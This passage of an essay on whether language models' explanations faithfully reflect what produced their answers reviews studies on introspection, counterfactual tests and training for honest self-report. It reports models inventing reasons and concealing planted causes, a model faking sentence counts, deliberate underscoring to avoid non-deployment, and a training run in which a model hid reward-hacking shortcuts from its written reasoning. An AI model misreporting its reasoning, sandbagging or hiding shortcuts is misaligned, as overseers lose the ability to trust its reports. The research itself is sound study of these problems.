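| 4 | If her conduct makes no difference, she cannot improve her chances by repaying on time | Adds support: a consequence of the practice |

A reply adds support if someone who doubted the previous reply could still have grounds to accept the new one. The third reply adds none, because anyone who doubts that lenders should look only at a person's own conduct will also doubt that it is unfair to do otherwise. The fourth reply does add support, because a person can see the harm in leaving borrowers no way to improve their chances without having decided what fairness requires.

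The third reply restated an earlier reason, but the fourth gave a new one, so a user who gave up at round three would have missed it. The principle in round two also has a drawback, since it seems to rule out charging young drivers more for insurance. A user who asked "why?" a fifth time would be asking why it is good to let people improve their chances, and many people would be content to stop there. The exchange doesn't show whether anything in the four replies played a part in the model's judgement.

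### Explanation as a search for common ground

An explanation can also fail when good reasons exist but the explainer does not find one the listener can use. Truong and colleagues give the example of an engineer who has to explain to a doctor a diagnostic system that combines the results of many decision trees. The doctor would understand a comparison with seeking second opinions, but the engineer may start with the mathematics and run out of time.

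One model represents the explainer's knowledge as a network of linked concepts, some of which the listener shares. The explainer tries one concept after another until she hits a shared one, then leads the listener along the links to the new idea. If the explainer has N concepts, including the one to be explained, and the listener shares K of them, the average number of attempts is N/(K + 1). With 300 concepts, that is about 27 attempts if 10 are shared and 10 attempts if 29 are shared. With the same number of shared concepts, a more knowledgeable explainer needs more attempts on average.

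Neither party knows how much they share, and each failure suggests that they share less than they hoped. Suppose they start out thinking that every amount of overlap is equally likely. The first attempt then has an even chance of success. If it fails, the second has about one chance in three, and if that fails too, the third has about one in four. If success is worth 10 points and each attempt uses up 3, the first two attempts are worth making, because they earn 5 and 3.3 points on average, but the third is not, because it earns only 2.5. It is therefore sensible for them to give up after two failures, even though the next concept they tried might have been the one they needed. People who are confident that they share a certain amount will carry on for longer.

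Truong and colleagues regard their result as conservative because several of their assumptions make explaining easier than it is. Both parties are honest and want the explanation to succeed, every concept links directly to every other, and the listener accepts any chain of links, however long. But another assumption makes explaining harder than it is. In the formula, concepts are chosen at random, whereas a sensible engineer would guess what a doctor knows, and the doctor could point out the word she didn't understand. The household robot that keeps a record of what its owner knows would have a similar advantage.

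So the model shows that explanation can fail between people who share enough for it to succeed, but not that it usually does. When it fails, the listener can still reject the advice instead of trusting it, as the paper acknowledges. The warning about spurious explanations doesn't come from the model, because an honest explainer never leads the listener along a false link.

Truong and colleagues suggest relying on a system's verifiable record of accuracy in a particular field when explanation fails, much as people trust a calculator without following its workings. A loan officer could use such a record to decide how much weight to give the system's advice, but an applicant could not learn from it why the bank refused her.

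## Do a language model's stated reasons match what produced its answer?

If the bank's adviser is a language model, the applicant can't tell from the wording of its stated reason whether that reason produced its answer. Researchers can test this by changing her application, running the model again and comparing its explanations with what changed its answers.

### Can a model draw on what produced its answer?

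If Sarkar is right, there is little need for such experiments. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a user asks a language model to explain an answer, the model runs again and predicts a new piece of text.
2. A true account of what produced the answer would have to reflect such things as the training data, the numbers inside the model and the internal activity behind that answer.
3. If the model has no access to this information while it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect it.
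4. The model has no access to it.
5. So the explanation is not a true account of what produced the answer.

The first two premises are hard to fault. The third holds only if "reflect" means "draw on", because people can describe a cause correctly without having observed it. A retired bank manager who has never seen the system might correctly guess that it refused the applicant because of her debts. A model's explanation of its own answer could likewise be correct without drawing on the process that produced the answer.

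Sarkar's argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, and Sarkar offers little support for it beyond studies in which models misreported the reasons for their answers. Sarkar also mentions one study in which models' explanations of which inputs mattered were about as good as LIME's.

The design of language models allows them some access to what produced their answers. At each step, a mechanism called attention lets the model use the internal states it computed for earlier text. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes how a model explaining its answer can use its state from the point at which it gave that answer. When a model answers "refuse" to a loan application and then writes "because of your debts", some of the internal activity behind "refuse" is still available to it. It has no similar way to look up which past loans shaped its judgement during training.

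So the fourth premise looks right about the training data but is unproven for the model's internal activity. Herrewijnen and colleagues repeat Sarkar's argument but conclude only that real introspection is unlikely.

Sarkar wants chatbots to answer a request for reasons with a disclaimer that they cannot explain their own behaviour, followed by arguments for and against the answer. The disclaimer would be false if a model's explanations did draw on what produced its answers, but the arguments would still be useful.

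### People also guess at their reasons

People often fail Sarkar's standard too. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

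In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Those who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, learning the pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box.

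Nisbett and Wilson also retold an experiment from 1931, in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Most soon thought of tying a weight to a cord and making a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which helped no one solve the problem. All of them credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

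Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by applying general ideas about what usually causes such choices, rather than by observing the actual cause. These explanations are therefore accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it is not. An outsider with the same ideas should give much the same explanation. In experiments on helping strangers in distress, for example, participants insisted that the presence of other bystanders had not affected them, though it had. People who only heard the experiments described also expected bystanders to make no difference.

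The two psychologists looked for situations in which people would be wrong about their reasons, so their results don't show how often this happens in ordinary life. Philosophers still dispute what the stocking study shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to be about. For instance, a shopper might correctly report that the last pair felt smoother without knowing that its position was the cause.

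The experiments suggest that when a language model gives an accurate reason for its answer, it is useful to check whether another model that saw only the question and the answer would have given the same reason.

### Does the explanation mention what changed the answer?

The most direct test of a stated reason is to add something to the input and see whether the answer changes. In an invented example, researchers insert the word "rusty" before "car" in 100 loan applications, and then look for the rust in the model's explanations:

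| | Explanation mentions the rust | Explanation leaves it out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice changed | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Advice stayed the same | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

In 2023, Atanasova and colleagues proposed an early version of the test that used only the top row, which would give this model 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent. But a model could score 100 per cent by copying out the whole application every time, which would tell the applicant nothing. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) points out that a useful explanation also leaves out what made no difference, so it proposes measuring the correlation between how much the added word influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it.

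Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, simplified this to a measure called the Phi-CCT, which needs only the numbers in the table. One multiplies the two cells in which influence and mention agree, subtracts the product of the two in which they disagree, and divides by the square root of the four totals multiplied together:

(30 × 45 − 10 × 15) / √(40 × 60 × 45 × 55) = 1,200 / 2,437 ≈ 0.49

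The score is 1 if the explanations mention the word whenever it changed the answer and never otherwise, and 0 if mentioning the word is unrelated to whether it changed the answer. A model that mentioned the rust nine times out of ten, regardless of its effect, would score 90 per cent on the early test and 0 on this one.

The correlation also depends on how often the added word matters. Suppose the model still mentions the rust in 75 per cent of the cases where the word changed the advice and 25 per cent of the others, but the advice changes in only 40 of 1,000 applications. The correlation drops to 0.22, because the 240 needless mentions far outnumber the 30 useful ones. In one of Siegel and colleagues' sets of questions, only 1.4 per cent of the added words changed a large model's answer, and short explanations scored better than thorough ones because they contained fewer needless mentions.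 The researchers therefore also used a measure that keeps the two rates of mention separate and compares explanations of several lengths.

Researchers tested 75 models by inserting random adjectives and adverbs into common-sense questions. In one, an older man was sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and the model had to judge whether the text showed that the man was outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B gave a very high probability that the text left this open. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave a 94 per cent probability that he was outdoors. Its stated reason was that he was sweeping the ground, but that was also true in the first version, so the sweeping alone could not account for the change.

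Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests of this kind suit language models, whose answers can change when someone removes a comma. "Greyish" may have changed the answer only because the answer was unstable, not because the word counted as a reason. The explanation is still flawed, since the word did change the answer. But a model that fails to report the effect of a stray adjective might still correctly report the effect of an applicant's income.

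Within each family of models that could follow instructions, the larger ones gave more faithful explanations. Siegel and colleagues warn against reading too much into this result. On common-sense questions, a capable model's real reasons are probably ones people would accept, so giving different reasons would have no advantage.

### Does the explanation help to predict the model?

Another test is whether an explanation leads people to predict the system's other answers correctly. Suppose the system refuses a loan to an applicant with heavy debts and an old car, and explains that the debts decided it. Someone who believes this should expect it to refuse a similar applicant who has the same debts but a new car. If it lends to the second applicant, the explanation was misleading.

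Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measure. A predictor sees a model's answer to one case and guesses its answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The normalised simulatability gain is the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

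If the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time without the explanations and 86 per cent with them, the explanations have removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. A gain of zero means the explanations did not help, and a negative gain means they misled the predictor on average.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most of the cases came from real records on topics such as heart disease, income and employees who quit, and the rest were moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. The two cases in each pair differed in at most two features. Five language models, including some of the 18, acted as predictors.

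Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with gains from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. Raw accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The result held when the researchers changed the predictors, the wording of the requests or the permitted distance between cases. No explanation could have removed all of the remaining error, because models sometimes answer the same question differently. For one of the models, even a perfect predictor could have reached a gain of only about 78 per cent.

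This is good evidence that stated reasons carry information about how models behave. It does not show that the information comes from inside the model, since an outsider's sensible guess about heart disease might help a predictor as much. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped the predictor more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the borrowed ones.

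They take the difference as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is consistent, but the borrowed explanations produced around nine-tenths of the gain, so most of what helped the predictors was available to an outsider, much as Nisbett and Wilson would have expected. The remaining tenth doesn't have to come from a model looking back at a particular answer. A model that generally gives age a lot of weight may both judge patients by age and mention age in its explanations. Those explanations would then reveal its habits without drawing on any trace of the particular judgement.

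Despite the average gains, between about 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The average gain was only 6 per cent for dilemmas of this kind, compared with nearly 43 per cent for predictions of diabetes.

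### Can a model identify what would change its answer?

A loan applicant may care less about the system's reasons than about what would get her the loan. A model can tell her that it would have recommended lending if she had owed $3,000 less, and anyone can check this by giving it the same application with the lower debt.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this check on ten models from two families. Each model classified a text, such as a film review, as positive or negative. It then edited the text as little as possible to reverse its own verdict, and classified the edited version to see whether the verdict changed. Larger models succeeded far more often, with the success rate rising by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size.

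This does not show growing self-knowledge, because a model can pass by understanding reviews. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" would reverse almost any reader's verdict on a film. The study did not compare the models' edits with edits by outsiders, a comparison that Mayne and colleagues' method would have allowed.

In some runs of the same study, the researchers asked the model to identify the reasons for its verdict before it edited the text. The edits then fell more often on words that people had marked as important, which made the explanations look more sensible. But the edits also reversed the verdict less often, which suggests that the explanations were less faithful.

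The studies disagree about whether bigger models explain themselves better. Siegel and colleagues found a clear improvement with size, as did Kalyvas and colleagues. Mayne and colleagues found it in one family of small and medium-sized models but saw no clear trend among the leading commercial ones, and they suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of ability. The tests may also be measuring different things. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy, and its results can change with the task and the model.

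### Invented reasons

In a few experiments, researchers knew what had produced the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, as it added two-digit numbers such as 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one.

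The model's explanation that it carried the one justifies the answer of 95, but it is false as an account of how the model produced that answer. The model presumably learned to describe addition from texts that people wrote, but it could not have learned to describe its own method from any text.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted a cause themselves. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and inserted a sentence into the model's chain of thought that told it to leave out an obvious choice. Some of these sentences gave a hateful reason, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. Others gave a milder one, that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. Without the insertion, the obvious choice appeared in more than 99 per cent of lists. Afterwards the researchers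 asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein:

| Model | Lists that still included the obvious choice (hateful / mild reason) | Replies that acknowledged the inserted reason (hateful / mild) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% / 44% | 5% / 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% / 7% | 18% / 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% / 14% | 1% / 14% |

The models usually made something up instead, for example that they had wanted a range of scientific fields.

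Qwen3-235B evidently had access to the inserted reasons in many cases when it was questioned, since it could hardly have guessed the mild ones 71 per cent of the time. This matters because some chat systems delete a model's reasoning after each turn, and the replies would prove little if the inserted text had been deleted before the question. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 are harder to interpret because it often kept Einstein or his equivalent in the list. Hao and colleagues describe asking the question after every run with an insertion, so there was sometimes no omission to explain. They counted a reply as an acknowledgement only if it both repeated the reason and accepted it as the model's own, which they admit makes the rates conservative.

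The researchers conclude that the models conceal the influence. In the smallest model, they found that internal patterns associated with flattery and dishonesty were active while it wrote the invented reasons. This is weak evidence that the model was hiding a cause it had detected, because similar patterns might appear in any reply strongly aimed at pleasing the user. When the researchers put a similar instruction in the user's message instead, DeepSeek-R1 readily explained that the user had told it to leave the name out.

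Another objection to planted causes, from Mayne and colleagues, is that models follow such cues less often as they improve, so a test that depends on them has little left to measure. A planted hatred of humans is also very different from the debts and incomes that normally decide a loan. Nisbett and Wilson's account would predict that models explain themselves better when the real cause is plausible, and all three models did acknowledge the mild reasons more often than the hateful ones. But a plausible cause does not guarantee an accurate explanation. When Mayne and colleagues studied predictions of people's income, misleading explanations were more common if education or occupation changed between the two cases, even though both are obvious influences on income.

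*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examined the reasoning that models wrote before their answers. Eight models answered factual questions after seeing a document that contradicted the correct answer. In one version, a user offered the document as a source. In the other, the instructions told the model to rely on its own knowledge. In 71 cases, a model followed the document in one version and rejected it in the other, yet its reasoning in the two versions was nearly as similar as when a model kept the same answer (an average similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.82). The average for reasoning about unrelated questions was 0.14.

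Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, was given a document that called the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki a politician. In both versions, it wrote that he had discovered a comet and taught the guitar, but it then partly accepted the document in one and rejected it in the other.

Jeripity Venkata concludes that the argument a model writes is the wrong place to look for what drove its decision. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the study removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts. A model would use those phrases to explain why it had trusted or ignored the document. What remained was mostly a list of facts about Seki, and there was no reason to expect that list to change.

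The models' ratings of their own confidence were slightly more informative. On obscure questions, the models tended to be more confident if they had known the answer before seeing the document, but prior knowledge accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in their ratings, far too little to help anyone judge a single answer.

### What an omitted cause leaves open

Eftekharizadeh shows that a model can leave the real cause out of its explanation even when it had access to that cause while explaining itself. The experiment used multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This sentence made three small models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The models then had to complete the text "Why did you choose (X)? Because". Two of them named the expert in fewer than 2 per cent of their explanations,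 and the third in about 6 per cent.

Part of the reason may be that "Why did you choose X?" can be a request for a justification, and a model that reads it that way will list arguments for X. The explanations also ended after a few dozen words, although a check found only a handful that stopped just before naming the expert.

Two accounts fit these results equally well. The model may have ignored the expert's opinion when it wrote the explanation and looked for a plausible argument to support its answer. Or the opinion may have shaped the explanation without appearing in it, as a rumour might change which arguments a juror chooses even if the juror never mentions it. More transcripts cannot show which account is right, because the text would look the same either way. Nor would it settle the question if a model named the expert, since it could have reread the question and inferred that the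 opinion influenced its answer, as any outsider could.

Eftekharizadeh therefore examined the models' internal states, which contained clear information about which option the expert had named. If the explanation used this information, removing or altering it should shift what the model was about to write. Such edits had little or no effect in two of the models. In Llama-3.2-3B they had a somewhat larger effect, which random edits did not match. But edits derived in the same way from data with the expert's choices scrambled produced 61 to 76 per cent of that effect, so most of it did not depend on information about which option the expert had named. A fourth model passed the test on one measure, but the real and scrambled edits differed in size, so the comparison was not quite fair.

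Eftekharizadeh leaves open whether the explanations used the expert's opinion, because the information could have taken a route that the experiment did not test. In either case, an applicant whose explanation leaves out the real cause has received an unfaithful reason, but the answer affects what developers should try next. If information about the cause is available when the model writes its explanation but goes unmentioned, they may be able to train the model to report it. If that information isn't available, rewarding the model for better explanations might only train it to produce more convincing guesses.

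## Can a model be trained to report why it answered as it did?

Developers can reward a language model for true explanations rather than convincing ones only if they know what produced its answers, and usually they don't. Researchers have therefore trained models to report things that can be checked, such as how a model would respond to a prompt, how it weighs preferences that the researchers planted, or whether its answer broke an instruction.

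### What an outsider could not guess

A person can tell she is hungry without observing her own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it from what she does. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) applies the idea to language models, examining whether a model's report about itself depends on its internal state or only on evidence that anyone could use.

One example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. When a model was asked to report whether its temperature was high or low, it generally reported a high temperature if the request was for a "crazy" sentence and a low one if the request was for a factual sentence, whatever the setting was. Anyone who had seen the request could have made the same guess, so a correct report would not show that the model was reading the setting.

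A report can also be accurate without depending on the model's state. As *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the usual design for language models, because its developers trained it to, not because it inspected its own structure.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, turned this idea into a test. They asked whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model that has studied that behaviour. One pairing worked like this:

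1. The researchers collected Llama 3.1 70B's answers to many short prompts. Asked which country comes next after Laos, Peru and Fiji, for instance, a model might answer "Togo".
2. They trained Llama to answer questions about those answers, such as what the second character of its response would be ("o"), without writing any reasoning first.
3. They trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples about Llama.
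4. They asked both models about Llama's answers to sets of prompts that neither had seen in training.

Llama predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o, so the advantage in self-prediction cannot come from one model being more capable. More training would not have closed the gap either, since GPT-4o made no real progress at predicting Llama after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, was less than one percentage point better at predicting itself than other models were at predicting it.

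The researchers also tested whether a model's predictions about itself would change when its behaviour did. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it further on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This further training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

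Binder and colleagues suggest that the model begins to compute its answer internally and then identifies the property it was asked about. This would explain why models did no better than guessing the most common result when the answer was long. For example, they could not predict the length of their own responses or whether a film review they wrote would be favourable. Models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they themselves would switch answers when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 per cent of the time.

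Later results are mixed. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, compared newer models without training any of them for the task. On tests such as predicting a particular word in its next response, a model predicted its own behavior better, on average, than other models did. But this was an easier test than the earlier one, because the other models had not been trained on the behavior of the model they were predicting, as GPT-4o had been on Llama's.

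Song and colleagues found no such advantage in judgements about grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they compared models' replies about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

### Reporting planted preferences

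Predicting an answer, even perfectly, doesn't explain it. A loan officer may know that she will refuse an application and still be wrong about why. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether a model knows its reasons by instilling some of those reasons themselves.

The researchers made up preferences for 100 characters, including Macbeth, who was choosing between flats, and Thor, who was choosing between refrigerators. The options differed in five features, such as a flat's ceiling height and floor area, and each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each feature. With weights of −60 for ceiling height and +20 for floor area, Macbeth would tend to choose the flat with the lower ceiling even if it was smaller.

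The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The examples showed which flat Macbeth chose but never his weights. The models then made new choices on each character's behalf, and from these the researchers worked out what weights the models were using. These weights were close to the planted ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87.

Next, in separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to imagine making such a choice and to report how heavily it was weighing each feature. The model could not look back at its earlier choices, and it could do little to guess the weights from common sense because they were random. TheSreported weights correlated with the ones it used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original versions of the two models, which had never learned the preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

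The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tried choices by characters who had not appeared in the first training, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. For these, the models had to rely on their existing ideas of what the character would like.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
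|---|---|---|
| Planted preferences, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted preferences, after | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55 per cent. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best result for people reporting on their own choices is about 0.80.

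The improvement in reporting existing preferences matters most in practice, because nobody plants the preferences of a real lending system, but it is also the easiest to doubt. Common sense was little help in the earlier tests because the weights were random, but it can help predict which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Training may have taught the models to put ordinary expectations into numbers more accurately, and an outsider might have learned to do that as well.

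Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models looked inward. The models may have learned to report a preference as a side effect of learning it. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trained models to describe a wide range of behaviours they had picked up in training, also leaves open whether its models looked inward. Models do not automatically learn to report what they have learned to do, however. Those in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) learned to make the right decisions long before they could report on them faithfully, and the ability to report then appeared quite suddenly.

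### Rewarding a mention only when it is true

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) based a reward on comparing a word's influence on the answer with its mention in the explanation. In one illustration, the researchers tell the model that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and ask why. The model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When they insert "secretly" before "stayed", it answers that Jordan wanted to take the credit. Because the word changed the answer, the explanation earns the reward only if it mentions the word. If the answer had stayed the same, the explanation would have earned the reward only if it left the word out.

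Half of the insertions in the training data changed the answer and half did not, so a model that always or never mentioned them would be right only half the time. The researchers trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. With single inserted words, the correlation between whether the word changed the answer and whether the model mentioned it rose from near zero to 0.54 in Llama and 0.40 in Qwen. If Llama mentioned the word in half of its explanations, a correlation of 0.54 would mean it was right in about 77 cases out of 100.

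With hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the correlations were 0.66 and 0.61. These figures need some caution because the paper gives the same pair for a different test, in which the models only answered yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision.

In that other test, training on yes-or-no answers made the models much better at detecting which insertions had mattered. The improvement did not carry over to their explanations, in which they often stated that the word had made no difference. A model can evidently learn to detect an influence and still leave it out when explaining its answer.

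The rewarded models kept their gains on new sets of questions, where the correlation reached 0.69, but mostly lost them when the type of insertion changed. Training on single words alone helped Llama with hints, where it scored 0.18, but did not help Qwen. Training on hints did not help either model with single words. A lending model trained to mention stray adjectives might therefore still not mention the applicant's postcode.

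Another weakness of the method is that Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the original model's answers but did not update these records as training changed the model. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the model's decisions shifting to match the old records more closely. They also found that the explanations became shorter, particularly when the model mentioned no influence, so a reader learns less about anything other than the insertions' influence.

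The reward also doesn't require the model to examine its own internal state. When it writes the explanation, both the hint and its answer are in its context, so it could infer that the hint influenced the answer, as any reader might. Training a second model on the same examples, as Binder and colleagues did, would show how much of the improvement can be matched without access to the first model's internal state.

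### Confessing to a broken instruction

A model's report on whether it followed its instructions is easier to check. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault.

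In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts did not match. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

Averaged across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of all cases, including those in which it did nothing wrong. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, gives a fuller breakdown for five tests of invented facts. The model invented something and admitted it in 39.2 per cent of cases, and invented something without admitting it in 2.9 per cent, so it failed to admit about 7 per cent of its inventions. In another 11 per cent of cases, it confessed to inventing something when it had not, which amounts to about a fifth of the answers without inventions.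 In one of the 12 tests overall, it confessed to less than half of its misbehaviour.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why they expect honest confessions to earn more reward than false ones. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming task and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the program that grades its answer, so that trying the trick earns more reward on average. If the model denies the trick, the denial might succeed half the time, but an admission that shows exactly how the trick worked is easy to verify and should succeed more often. The argument is convincing for blatant tricks but weaker for subtle faults, because a grader that cannot find the fault in an answer may be unable to refute a confession that reports none.

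A confession mostly compares an answer with its instructions, both of which are in the text. To report why it gave an answer, a model would have to identify what influenced it, and that influence may not appear in the text. Barak and colleagues came across this difference in a test of whether a model would deliberately score badly. The instructions said that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50 per cent. In many of the apparent failures to confess, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the limit.

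They also gave confessions to a monitoring program that had to detect whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. The program did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought in many cases. A model writing a confession can draw on the internal states behind its answer. To find out how much this helps, Barak and colleagues propose comparing confessions about a model's own answers with confessions about another model's.

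### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can also make a model's account of itself less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from the company's released models, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

According to the report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A developer who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working.

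The 61 per cent measures vocabulary, not how many shortcuts the model openly discussed. If the model went from taking 100 shortcuts to taking 126, the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number it left out would have risen from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the change.

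Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It was one small run, but the result is what one would expect if the model could escape the penalty by writing less about its shortcuts. OpenAI's confessions avoid this incentive by rewarding honest admissions, and Cheah and colleagues do so by rewarding the mention of a factor only if it made a difference.

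### Does it have to be introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even privileged access would not amount to introspection in a strong sense. The model would also have to represent its own states as such, for instance by registering that it had guessed an answer. A model uses its internal states in everything it does. When it labels a review as favourable, it draws on a state that reflects the review's tone, but nobody calls that introspection. Singh and colleagues imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal number gets too high. Such a rule could be very reliable without monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

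By this standard, the models Binder and colleagues tested may only have been simulating their answers, and the models Plunkett and colleagues tested may have been repeating stored facts about themselves.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments that seemed to show more. In one, researchers had used a model's internal activity to sort sentences about everyday conduct into two groups, and the model learned to predict the group for new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the words did at least as well.

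In another experiment, a researcher had added a pattern that stood for some concept directly to the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models, and the models could sometimes detect this. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment on four openly available models and added cases in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported these cases as tampering too, so they may have been detecting that something was unusual rather than that someone had altered their states. The Claude models from the original experiment, which were not available to outsiders, might have done better.

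One reply is that people who ask for reasons need an accurate report, however the model produces it. If a lending system reports that debts count twice as much as the age of the car, and its decisions are consistent with this, the applicant can act on the report whether or not the system introspected. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether models introspect, but they still expect accurate reports to help people judge when to trust a model.

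The reply works well against the demand that a model represent its own states as such, but less well against the demand that its reports depend on those states. If the bank retrains its system to give more weight to the age of the car, a report that depends on the weights will change with them, but a memorised one will still give the applicant's debts as the reason. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training can produce reports that bypass the internal state they are supposed to describe, and that researchers could correct this by altering the state during training. The GPT-4o that Binder and colleagues retrained adjusted its predictions without such help, but it was right about its new behaviour only about a third of the time.

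## Does an explanation that satisfies people also help them?

People may be as satisfied with an explanation that tells them nothing as with an accurate one. Researchers call an explanation "placebic" if it has the form of an explanation but adds no information. The idea comes from a psychology experiment at a photocopier.

### An empty reason at the photocopier

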